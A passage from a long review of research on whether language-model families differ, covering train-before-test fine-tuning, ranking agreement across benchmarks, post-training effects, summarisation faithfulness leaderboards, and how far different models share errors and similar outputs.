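Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained small models, about a seventeenth the size of the 7-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned. The larger public models that Mayilvahanan's team added to the analysis mostly fitted the pattern, but some fell on a noticeably different curve. The team suspects the cause is a difference in how those models turn tokens into numbers and back, which would mean that some design choices do matter.

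The formula also does not show how much computing power a model needs to reach a given loss, and one design may need much less than another.

"Llama" in this experiment means a network design, whereas Meta's Llama family also has its own pretraining data. If data determines the curve, two families trained on very different text should perform differently even when their designs are the same. The experiment supports the claim that data matters more than design, but it is also a reason to expect real families to differ.

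### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) applied train-before-test to 56 public models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. None had been separately instruction-tuned.

Some researchers suspected that newer models did well on popular tests because developers had included more test-like material in pretraining. This isn't cheating, since the material need not contain any of the actual questions. But it makes a model trained on that material look more capable than one that wasn't trained on the test format.

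The two main tests were MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems in words. To compare newer and older models fairly, the researchers first had to allow for the computing power spent on pretraining. They estimated this as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, for example, needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted this equation:

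A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is its computing power and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy rises with computing power at a rate α, but only above a threshold c. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The important number is θ, the average lead in accuracy of newer models over older ones with the same computing power.

The researchers next fine-tuned every model on the same material and fitted the equation again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems:

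| Test | Lead of newer models before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither of the remaining leads was statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar training.

Another explanation is that heavy fine-tuning hides real differences. To examine how the gap arises, the researchers took only older models and fine-tuned one copy of each. The fine-tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, so this fine-tuning alone could produce gaps like those between newer and older models. When the copies and the originals were then both given the full fine-tuning, the leads fell to 0.6 points.

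The newer models' lead also depended on the format of the questions. On two other tests, they had no significant lead when the researchers measured which answer each model gave the highest probability, but a large one when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers removed the list of options. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without having much more knowledge.

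### Three families compared

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared three model families whose training data probably contained very different amounts of test-like material. Pythia was trained on The Pile, which is unlikely to contain much of it. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, which may contain more. Qwen 1.5's developer deliberately included examples of instructions and answers.

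Before fine-tuning, Qwen had the best scores for its computing power on both tests, and every Pythia model, whatever its size, did no better than guessing. After the same fine-tuning, all three families improved with computing power in much the same way, and none had a clear advantage.

Models pretrained with more computing power still did better, and the comparison allowed for that. A developer can use the same amount of computing power to train a small model on a lot of data or a large one on less. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, because their pretraining had taken similar amounts of computing power. The smaller model is much cheaper to run, so the choice between families can still matter in practice.

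The method also depends on good training examples, which can be hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four maths datasets. Its accuracy on a separate maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the training dataset. This is strong evidence that data matters, but it also means a comparison between model families could come out differently with another set of examples.

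They therefore replaced the practice material with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first trains on one question with a known answer. It then answers each test question 32 times, and training rewards the most common answer, without checking it against the correct one.

Wang and Heckel gave the same reinforcement learning to a version of Qwen 2.5 made for maths and to several models that other researchers had produced by training it further. In the published scores, the further-trained models led the original by an average of 27.07 points. After the reinforcement learning, almost none of that lead remained. For a Llama model, a lead of 49.4 points on one maths test fell to 5.75.

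The published scores came from different papers, so differences in testing may explain part of the original gap. One model, trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, was an exception and kept a consistent lead. This suggests that some training data adds ability that brief further training cannot replace.

These results mostly compare versions of one model, so they are weaker evidence about whether families differ. Wang and Heckel also tested several families on diagnosing patients from written records, where the same preparation raised the smallest Gemma 3 model from 21.9% to 42.3% and a medical version of Gemma from 69.4% to 86%. The gap between the two hardly changed.

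### From test questions to summaries

The most careful experiments in this debate used multiple-choice questions and maths problems, which have one correct answer, whereas a document has many acceptable summaries. Wang and Heckel's method, which rewards the most common answer, could not easily work for summarisation, because 32 summaries of the same article would probably all be different.

The training material also differs, because answers to arithmetic problems are usually right but many reference summaries are poor. If a faithful model and a less faithful one both learn from XSum's reference summaries, their scores may become similar partly because the faithful one gets worse. Equal scores would then be weak evidence of how well either model could summarise with better training.

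Fine-tuning also probably helps with only part of the task. A model can quickly learn how long a summary should be and what style to use, much as it can learn to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. Choosing the important points of a long report requires understanding it, and a few thousand examples are less likely to make models equal at that. Wang and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since fine-tuning made the models' ROUGE scores similar but not their relevance scores.

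Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuned models of different designs also followed the same trends on reading comprehension, a task closer to summarisation. This gives some reason to expect the findings to carry over. A direct test would fine-tune several families on careful human summaries, such as those by Zhang and colleagues' freelancers, and have people rate the models' summaries without knowing which model wrote each one.

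Even if such a test found no difference between families, the result would mainly matter to people who fine-tune their own models. Someone who uses GPT or Claude as supplied gets a model shaped by the data and training its developer chose, so that user would still see differences in training as differences between families.

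## The case that model families still differ

Fine-tuning can close a gap in test scores without making two models equally good. Researchers who think families still matter point to models that keep the same ranking after identical training, and to commercial products that developers continue to train privately. Most of their evidence again comes from tests other than summarisation.

### Rankings after the same fine-tuning

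Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used train-before-test mainly on two tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended it to 61 models and 24 tests, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The 61 models came from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, Yi and GPT-2) and had at most 14 billion parameters. The tests covered language, common sense, science, maths and medicine, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and none involved writing a summary.

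The researchers ranked the models on each test and compared the rankings. Before fine-tuning, Kendall's tau between two tests averaged 0.52, which means that two tests put about 76% of the pairs of models in the same order on average. After fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.76, or about 88% of the pairs, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. Putting five examples in the prompt without fine-tuning raised the average tau only to 0.61.

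Agreement between tests on how the models ranked rose after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had made the models equal, chance would have decided most of the rankings and agreement would have fallen. So some models are better starting points than others, and a model that does well on one test after fine-tuning will probably do well on the rest.

To find out how many separate strengths the scores reflect, the researchers used principal component analysis, which looks for a few hidden scales that can reproduce a large table of scores. With a single scale, the approximation is:

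score of model m on test t ≈ average score on t + w_t × s_m

Here s_m is the model's general strength, which is the same for every test, and w_t is how much the score on test t rises for each unit of strength. If a test has an average score of 60 and a w_t of 5, a model with a strength of 2 should score about 70, and one with a strength of −1 about 55.

A single scale accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards. Any strength particular to one family, such as in maths, would be part of the remaining 14%, along with random error. So the models still differed after equal preparation, but mostly in overall ability.

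A family that was better at every test would have higher values of s_m, and its advantage would be part of the 86%. Family could therefore account for more than 14% of the differences.

### How much size and computing power explain

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt give the pretraining compute of 23 models without instruction tuning. In 240 of the 253 possible pairs, or 95%, the model with more compute also has greater general strength. This share is high partly because the largest compute figure is about 5,700 times the smallest. Among the 11 models with the most compute, it falls to 47 of 55 pairs, or 85%.

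The same pattern appears within families. The Pythia models span a 171-fold range of compute, and their average tau between tests after fine-tuning was 0.88. The Yi models differ less than twofold in compute, which left little difference in general strength to rank them by, and their average tau was only 0.30.

Agreement was also low among models of similar size. After fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.28 for models with about 7 billion parameters and 0.43 for those with about 9 billion. Models of the same size may be so close that chance decides their order, or each may have its own strengths. These groups are a poor guide to families, though, because the 7-billion group contained six Qwen models and two Gemma models, going by their names.

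Excluding one tie, the model with less compute was stronger in 12 pairs, 11 of which compared models from different families. Six of the 12 pairs included a Gemma model, and it was the stronger model each time. For example, Gemma 7B ranked above Llama 3 8B, a model of about the same size, despite having only 43% as much compute. Neither size nor compute explains that lead, so it probably comes from the data, the design or the training method.

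Qwen 1.5 models also appear in six of the pairs, and in all six they were weaker than expected for their compute. Their small size is a likely reason in four of those pairs, where very small Qwen models trained on a great deal of text ranked below larger Pythia models trained on much less text.

Some of these gaps may be tiny, since a ranking doesn't show how far apart two neighbours are. Still, the results suggest that people can mostly ignore family when choosing between a 1-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter model, but should test both models if each has 8 billion parameters.

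### How families respond to the same examples

Train-before-test could favour one family if the same examples help some families more than others.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, looked for differences between model families. Their main analysis covers ten base models of roughly 7 billion parameters each, without instruction tuning. They fine-tuned each model separately on ten English datasets, using 1,000 examples from each, and recorded how its scores changed on 12 tests of maths, coding, knowledge and following instructions.

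Models in the same family had similar patterns of gains and losses, even when another team had trained one of them further on Chinese or Japanese text. Such a model starts from the original's parameters, so the similarity could come from shared pretraining data as easily as from shared design.

The patterns also had a lot in common across families. About five hidden scales accounted for over 90% of the variation in how scores changed. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general collections of instructions, helped most models, while FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, worsened most scores.

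Some models gained from almost every dataset, while others gained very little. Two datasets could also have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another. Relationships between tests were much more stable across models, so training that improved one maths score tended to improve the other.

One reason may be that models learn best from familiar text. Harada and colleagues found larger gains when the base model could already predict the fine-tuning text well. Llama and Qwen were pretrained on different text, so they may predict different fine-tuning examples well. Differences between the families would then come from their pretraining data, an explanation both sides of the dispute could accept.

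The researchers also mapped 757 fine-tuned models by the probabilities they gave to the same texts. The models grouped by family rather than by fine-tuning dataset. Increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 20,000 moved them only slightly.

This map shows that training on a few thousand shared examples leaves most of the differences between families in place. Distance on the map doesn't measure quality, and two models that are far apart could write equally good summaries. None of the ten datasets was specifically for summarisation, so families might respond more evenly to training on summaries.

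### Tests too blunt to show a difference

Models that score equally after fine-tuning may be equally good, or the test may be unable to tell them apart. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example of the second case.

The study used 27 very small models, each with 16 million parameters, the same design and the same pretraining text. Of these, 26 came from federated training, in which many computers train a shared model without pooling their data, and their training settings varied. The other had ordinary pretraining, with all the text in one place.

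The researchers first measured each model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of its loss. A model with a perplexity of 89 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 89 of them, so lower is better. They then fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding:

| Model | Perplexity | GLUE score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 89 | 51.9 |
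| Federated, lowest perplexity | 216 | 52.3 |
| Federated, highest perplexity | 384 | 52.5 |
| No pretraining (five models) | Not reported | 50.9 to 52.6 |

The GLUE scores of all 27 pretrained models ranged only from 50.0 to 53.1. Models that started from random parameters, without pretraining, did just as well (last row). Models this small got nearly everything they could use on the test from the fine-tuning examples, so the scores are not evidence about their pretraining.

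Großer and colleagues tried to make the test more sensitive by removing 99% of the fine-tuning examples. The scores of five models then spread out, from 33.9 to 44.7. The model with ordinary pretraining came first, but the federated model that was best at predicting text came last, well behind the federated model that was worst at it. Training only the final part of each model didn't help either. If anything, models that were worse at predicting text then scored slightly higher.

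This is a warning about method more than evidence about Llama or GPT. The models are over 400 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model, and they could read only 128 tokens at a time. In the larger experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, fine-tuning did not hide the differences. For models without instruction tuning, perplexity before fine-tuning agreed well with test rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. (The researchers left Gemma out of this comparison because their software measured its perplexity unreliably.)

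The warning applies to summarisation because ROUGE is not very sensitive to differences in quality. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored similarly on ROUGE but not on relevance. Researchers who find no difference between families could check whether their test can detect one by including a model they already know is worse.

### Training after pretraining

Developers train commercial models a great deal after pretraining, and measures of pretraining don't capture the results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this argument about loss, in response to OpenAI's proposal that developers use loss to help set limits on how quickly their models advance. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.

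Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models show how much this can matter. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's argument, gives both the loss and a score on Anthropic's own index of general capability:

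| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130 in version 3.5 and 140 in version 3.7, again with little change in loss.

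Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results came from models that had only been pretrained, so these figures don't contradict them. Each comparison here involves a single developer, so the figures also don't show directly that families differ. But if one developer can gain 22 points without improving the loss, two developers could start from identical pretrained models and finish with very different products. It is unclear how much of that difference would appear in summaries, because an index of general capability may depend heavily on skills that a summariser rarely needs.

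Training on preferences can make models differ more directly. Suppose two developers start with the same model and ask raters to choose between a two-sentence summary and a longer one with background. The first developer's raters like the background, so the reward model scores the longer summary one point higher, which by Stiennon and colleagues' formula predicts that raters will prefer it 73% of the time. The second developer's raters want brevity, so that developer's reward model scores the longer summary one point lower and the prediction is 27%. Reinforcement learning would then train the two models to write summaries that differ in length and in how much outside content they include, although both were pretrained on the same text.

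Developers also use private data, including examples written by people they hire and, increasingly, text from their own earlier models. Outsiders can't check how much one company's private data overlaps with another's. Even if two companies trained on the same web text, the data they used to teach their models to answer requests might differ.

Some of the resulting differences are only defaults. A model that usually writes ten sentences can write three if the user asks, and the user can also tell it not to add outside content. Comparing models on a one-line request therefore measures their developers' choices of style as well as the models' ability to summarise. Strict instructions bring the comparison closer to measuring ability, but make it less representative of what most users will see.

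### Faithfulness leaderboards

Published leaderboards compare the products as supplied, without shared fine-tuning. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests of factual accuracy from Google, includes a "grounding" test of whether long answers stay true to a document in the prompt. This test measures something close to faithfulness in summarisation, though not all the requests are for summaries.

The table gives grounding scores out of 100. Most come from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), and the score for Claude comes from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*:

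| Model | Developer | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 54.7 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 36.2 |

The best models from the four developers differ by up to 19.5 points, far more than the margins of error of about 2 points. But OpenAI's two models are 33.4 points apart, a wider gap than the one between the developers' best models. Google's newer model also scored about 5 points below its older one. In late 2025, then, a model's developer and release date were both poor predictors of how faithful its summaries were.

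A more recent comparison, Fronset's *Best Models for Content Summarization & Synthesis* (2026), reports scores out of 10 from September 2026 for structured summaries. Fronset's business is helping customers find the cheapest model that is good enough for a task, and its scores cover overall quality, not just faithfulness. Three GPT models scored between 8.90 and 9.29, ahead of GLM-5.3 Flash at 8.62, Qwen 3.8 Max at 8.36 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.35.

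Here the difference between families looks larger than the difference within a family, at least for GPT. GPT-5.4 Nano scored highest, ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 models, so the family's lead isn't simply due to its newest models. The order also changed with the task, and Claude Opus 5 came first, with 8.85, at turning competing points of view into a decision.

The products also failed in different ways. Fronset judged 52.1% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's structured summaries to be failures, mostly because they contained invented information. It failed 22.1% of those from MiniMax M3, a Chinese developer's model, mostly because they were too short. A user can often fix a short summary by asking for more detail but may not notice an invention. Claude Opus 4.8 returned an answer on only 67% of attempts.

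Length can also distort a leaderboard that counts how many summaries contain an error. Suppose two models each have a 2% chance of adding an unsupported claim in any sentence. If one writes three sentences per summary and the other writes ten, about 6% of the first model's summaries and 18% of the second's will contain such a claim. The second model would look three times worse, although its sentences are just as reliable.

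Vectara, which builds search and question-answering software, runs a leaderboard that may have this problem. It gives every model the same private set of articles and the same prompt. A detection program then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Summaries that score 0.05 and 0.49 therefore count equally against a model, while one that scores 0.51 doesn't count against it.

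Vectara's researchers have acknowledged that automatic detectors have limitations. Their paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, a model judge guided by examples of hallucinations that people have marked, and reports that this approach substantially improves detection. Changing the detector can change which models look most faithful, so small gaps between families on any one of these leaderboards deserve little weight.

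## Whether different families make the same mistakes

Two models with the same leaderboard score may make the same mistakes or quite different ones. This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another's summaries.

Say two models each check 100 claims against a source, answering only "supported" or "unsupported", and each is right about 90 of them. A person then looks again at every claim on which they disagree and corrects any errors. The result depends on how far the two sets of ten mistakes overlap:

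| Claims that both models get wrong | Disagreements to check | Errors left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |

If both models are wrong about the same ten claims, they agree on everything, so the second check catches none of the mistakes and may do harm by making the person more confident. If they are wrong about different claims, every mistake shows up as a disagreement. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would be wrong about roughly one claim, because the second model would also be wrong about 10% of the ten claims the first model got wrong.

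### Agreement on wrong answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. They did this with answers from two public leaderboards:

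| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

If two models both answer a question wrong and choose among the wrong options at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time on HELM, where each question has three wrong options. They will match less often on Hugging Face, where most questions have nine. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than this.

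More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that on HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. Family mattered more on Hugging Face, where the same rise in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 7 and a shared base design adds 8.

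The chance figures are probably too low, because they assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. If 70% of people who miss a question choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the last, two of them will agree 54% of the time without influencing each other. A mistake in the answer key would also raise agreement, especially among the most accurate models, since they would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

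Two models may choose the same wrong answer simply because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate chance agreement on each question. This method can show that two models are unusually alike, but it would miss an error that all models share. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern followed the letters of the answer options, and it depended on one small Llama model.

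Kim and colleagues' measure also leaves out questions that only one model gets wrong, which are the ones where a second model helps. In the example of two models with ten mistakes each, but with four-option questions, suppose the models share five wrong questions and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those. Comparing their answers would then miss three errors. If they share only one wrong question, the same 60% rate means missing 0.6 errors on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* therefore divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. That gives 3/15, or 0.20, in the first case and 0.6/19, or 0.03, in the second.

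### Using several models as checkers

The strongest models seem to share many of their errors when they judge other models' work. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models picked the better of two answers in a standard test called RewardBench. Leading models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models, so mixing developers did almost nothing to reduce shared errors. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but the open-weight models made more errors.

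A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent judges. If n equally good judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Six leading models in this study had an average correlation of 0.44, so they were worth 6 ÷ 3.2, or about 1.9 independent judges.

Different families also appear to make some of the same mistakes when they check summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested how well models identify summaries with unsupported claims. Averaged over good and bad summaries, Qwen 2.5 was 73.2% accurate, Llama 3.3 77.5% and GPT-4o 79.5%. A majority vote of the three was 80.7% accurate. If their errors had been unrelated, and each model had been equally good at recognising good and bad summaries, the vote would have been about 86% accurate. o3-mini alone was 84.0% accurate.

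That shortfall suggests that the three families misjudged many of the same summaries. But the summaries came from articles chosen because automatic detectors often disagreed about them, so the summaries were unusually hard to judge. The families might share fewer errors on ordinary summaries.

A second model can still find errors that the first one misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the errors that models reported when reviewing the same work. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. Part of the gap may be because some models report more errors than others. Even so, running the same model again in a new context did not clearly change which errors it found, so a different model looks like the better choice for a second review.

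### Similar answers to open questions

Open-ended questions have no single correct answer, so researchers compare the answers with one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 such questions to 25 leading models, 50 times each. A program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored how similar each pair of embeddings was, with 1 meaning identical.

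The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some wording also matched, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues had no suitable baseline because they compared their results only with answers to unrelated questions. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-question pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity. However, Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so the shared question does not explain all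 of the similarity.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, took up this point and used a better baseline: how much one model's answers to the same question differ from each other. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 questions, and measured the distance between answers in 25 ways. They then calculated

N = (random distance − distance between models) ÷ (random distance − distance within one model)

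The random distance is the average for pairs drawn from all questions and models. N is 1 if two models differ no more than two answers from one model do, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. For overall meaning, the three distances are 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N is 0.719 ÷ 0.794, or about 0.9. The table gives N for some of the other features:

| Feature | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.905 |
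| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Emotional tone | 0.797 |
| Mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 0.715 |
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.505 |
| Length | 0.433 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.332 |
| Use of headings | 0.242 |
| Way of opening the answer | 0.115 |
| Way of closing the answer | 0.101 |

The models' answers were mostly similar in broad meaning, tone and grammar. But each model had its own vocabulary, layout and habits of opening and closing an answer, so a reader might easily tell two models' answers apart.

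It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five open-weight families between 2024 and 2026. The distance between models in overall meaning fell by 10%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. The sentence measure may be the better guide, since it correlated more closely with people's ratings of how similar two answers were in meaning (0.61, against 0.42). Answers from the same model became more alike on most features.

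Neither comparison shows whether people would differ more. For that, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used 390 questions in 13 languages that several people had already answered. They compared these answers with those of 23 open-weight models:

| Pairs of answers to the same question | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
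| The same model twice | 0.857 |

Switching models gave more variety than asking one model twice, but less than asking another person. Different models were more alike than different people in 12 of the 13 languages, the exception being Basque, where people were more alike.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. When Davey and colleagues cut all answers to the same maximum length, the result for one model answering repeatedly still held. They did not report the same check for different models, so length might account for part of the gap in that case.

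### The language of summaries

Summaries should vary less than answers to open questions, because the source limits what they can include. Even so, people's summaries of the same text differ more from one another than different models' summaries do, and *References Matter* found the widest gap in meaning and sentence structure. Each model wrote only one summary per text, so this comparison can't show how much of the variety among the models' summaries came from using different models.

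Liu and colleagues also analysed the language of the summaries in their main study, and found that all five models differed from people in much the same ways. The models used a less varied vocabulary. The ratio of distinct words to total words was 0.08 to 0.28 higher for the human summaries. The models wrote longer summaries, and longer texts repeat more words, but the ratio was still 0.06 to 0.21 higher for the human summaries when Liu and colleagues compared stretches of equal length.

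The models also wrote simpler sentences than people did, with fewer clauses inside other clauses and fewer words describing each noun. They followed the order of the source more closely too. For example, a person summarising a long legal report might begin with the decision, even if the report gives it last. These differences appeared in all five datasets and in all 24 languages of the EU legal texts.

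Simple sentences and a consistent vocabulary can make a summary easier to read, so these traits aren't necessarily faults. They also don't show that the five models write identically. For example, if people scored 0.70 for variety of vocabulary and two models scored 0.60 and 0.45, both models would score lower than people, but the gap between the models would be larger than the gap between people and the higher-scoring model.

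Summaries of novels only partly fit this pattern. In Hicke and colleagues' study, eight of the nine models wrote slightly simpler sentences than Wikipedia's editors. But averaged over all prompts, only Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the order of the story more closely than the editors did. The others followed it less closely, mainly when they were given only the title. How closely models keep to the source's order may therefore depend on the kind of text.

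### Omissions and distortions

Models that use similar language may still leave out different facts. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 13 models from the OLMo, Mistral, Llama and GPT families. The models summarised clinical trial abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts within limits of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. As the limit shrinks, a model has to drop what it treats as least important.

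The researchers used language models to list the claims in each source and check which ones each summary contained. They then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much two models agreed on what to include. Two summaries by the same model had an alpha of about 0.75 to 0.80. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families, so switching to a different family would often be no more likely to recover a missing point than switching to another model in the same family.

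The models' priorities correlated only weakly with the experts' priorities, at 0.24 on average. All three physicians in the study rated the statistical results of a trial 5 out of 5 for importance, but the models' summaries covered those results at a level equivalent to only 2.5. The experts were rating types of information, though, and might have chosen differently if they had written summaries themselves. They also disagreed with one another, particularly about astrophysics papers.

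Model families could omit the same things if they favour the same part of the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries of product reviews and news interviews matched the beginning of the source slightly better than the middle or end. Most models in Hicke and colleagues' study instead gave extra space to the endings of novels. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models favour the start of a text and others the end, so two families may overlook different parts.

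No published study appears to have tested directly whether different families distort the same points in the same source. *FaithBench* (2024) provides data for a small test. People marked the unsupported passages in summaries of 75 articles, each summarised by the same ten models from eight families. Researchers could check whether the marked passages concern the same facts. They would also need several summaries of each article from each model, to see whether two families share errors as often as one model repeats its own.

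Results from other tasks suggest that models from different families would make up some of the same things. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts it had made up, and other models tried to answer them. Across 13 models from four families, they picked the intended answer 54% of the time, against 25% by chance, and did better when the question came from their own family. Clues in the wording of the options may explain part of this.

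*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of computer code, found that 55% of the non-existent modules appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of the other inventions. Shared inventions might be rarer in summaries, because a summariser has the source and so has less need to guess.

### Shared data or shared training

Models may make similar mistakes because they learned from similar text, much of it from the public web. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* suggests that gaps in pretraining data explain the shared module names, since several models would have to guess at the same missing facts. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing the data. The experiments showing that pretraining data affects test scores more than model design does also did not examine which mistakes models make.

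Post-training could have the same effect if developers reward similar answers. Qiu and colleagues followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through post-training. The distance between their answers in overall meaning fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning on examples to 0.172 after training on preferences and 0.164 after further reinforcement learning. But in the later stages the models differed more in how they used headings and how they opened and closed answers.

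This is the most direct evidence about the cause, because it shows the models' answers becoming more alike during a known stage of training. However, it comes from only two models, both from the Allen Institute for AI, which may have used similar preference data for each. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

Skill may also matter. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and those that remain may be on questions that mislead almost any model. That would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more errors even when they come from different companies. Davey and colleagues likewise found that models' answers were less varied, relative to people's, in languages the models could translate into well. But more training data in a language could both improve translation and make answers less varied, so this finding does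 not rule out data as the cause.

Models' errors can look similar for reasons that have nothing to do with the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests shared data, feedback training and design as possible causes. But forecasters who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will all be wrong by the same amount in the same direction once it lands, even though none of them made a mistake.

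For now, shared pretraining data seems the more likely cause of shared factual errors, and preference training of similar choices about what to say. Researchers could test this on summaries by comparing two pairs of models. The first pair would have the same pretraining but different later training, and the second would be pretrained on different text but have the same later training. If the first pair's summaries had more factual errors in common, that would point to the pretraining data.

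## Medical records and medical research

Many doctors already use language models to summarise medical text. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of physicians reported using AI at work, and nearly 40% used it for summaries of research and standards of care.

Whether models or people write better medical summaries seems to depend on the source. Models have mostly matched or outperformed doctors at summarising patient records, while people have mostly matched or slightly outperformed models at summarising medical research.

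### Short clinical notes

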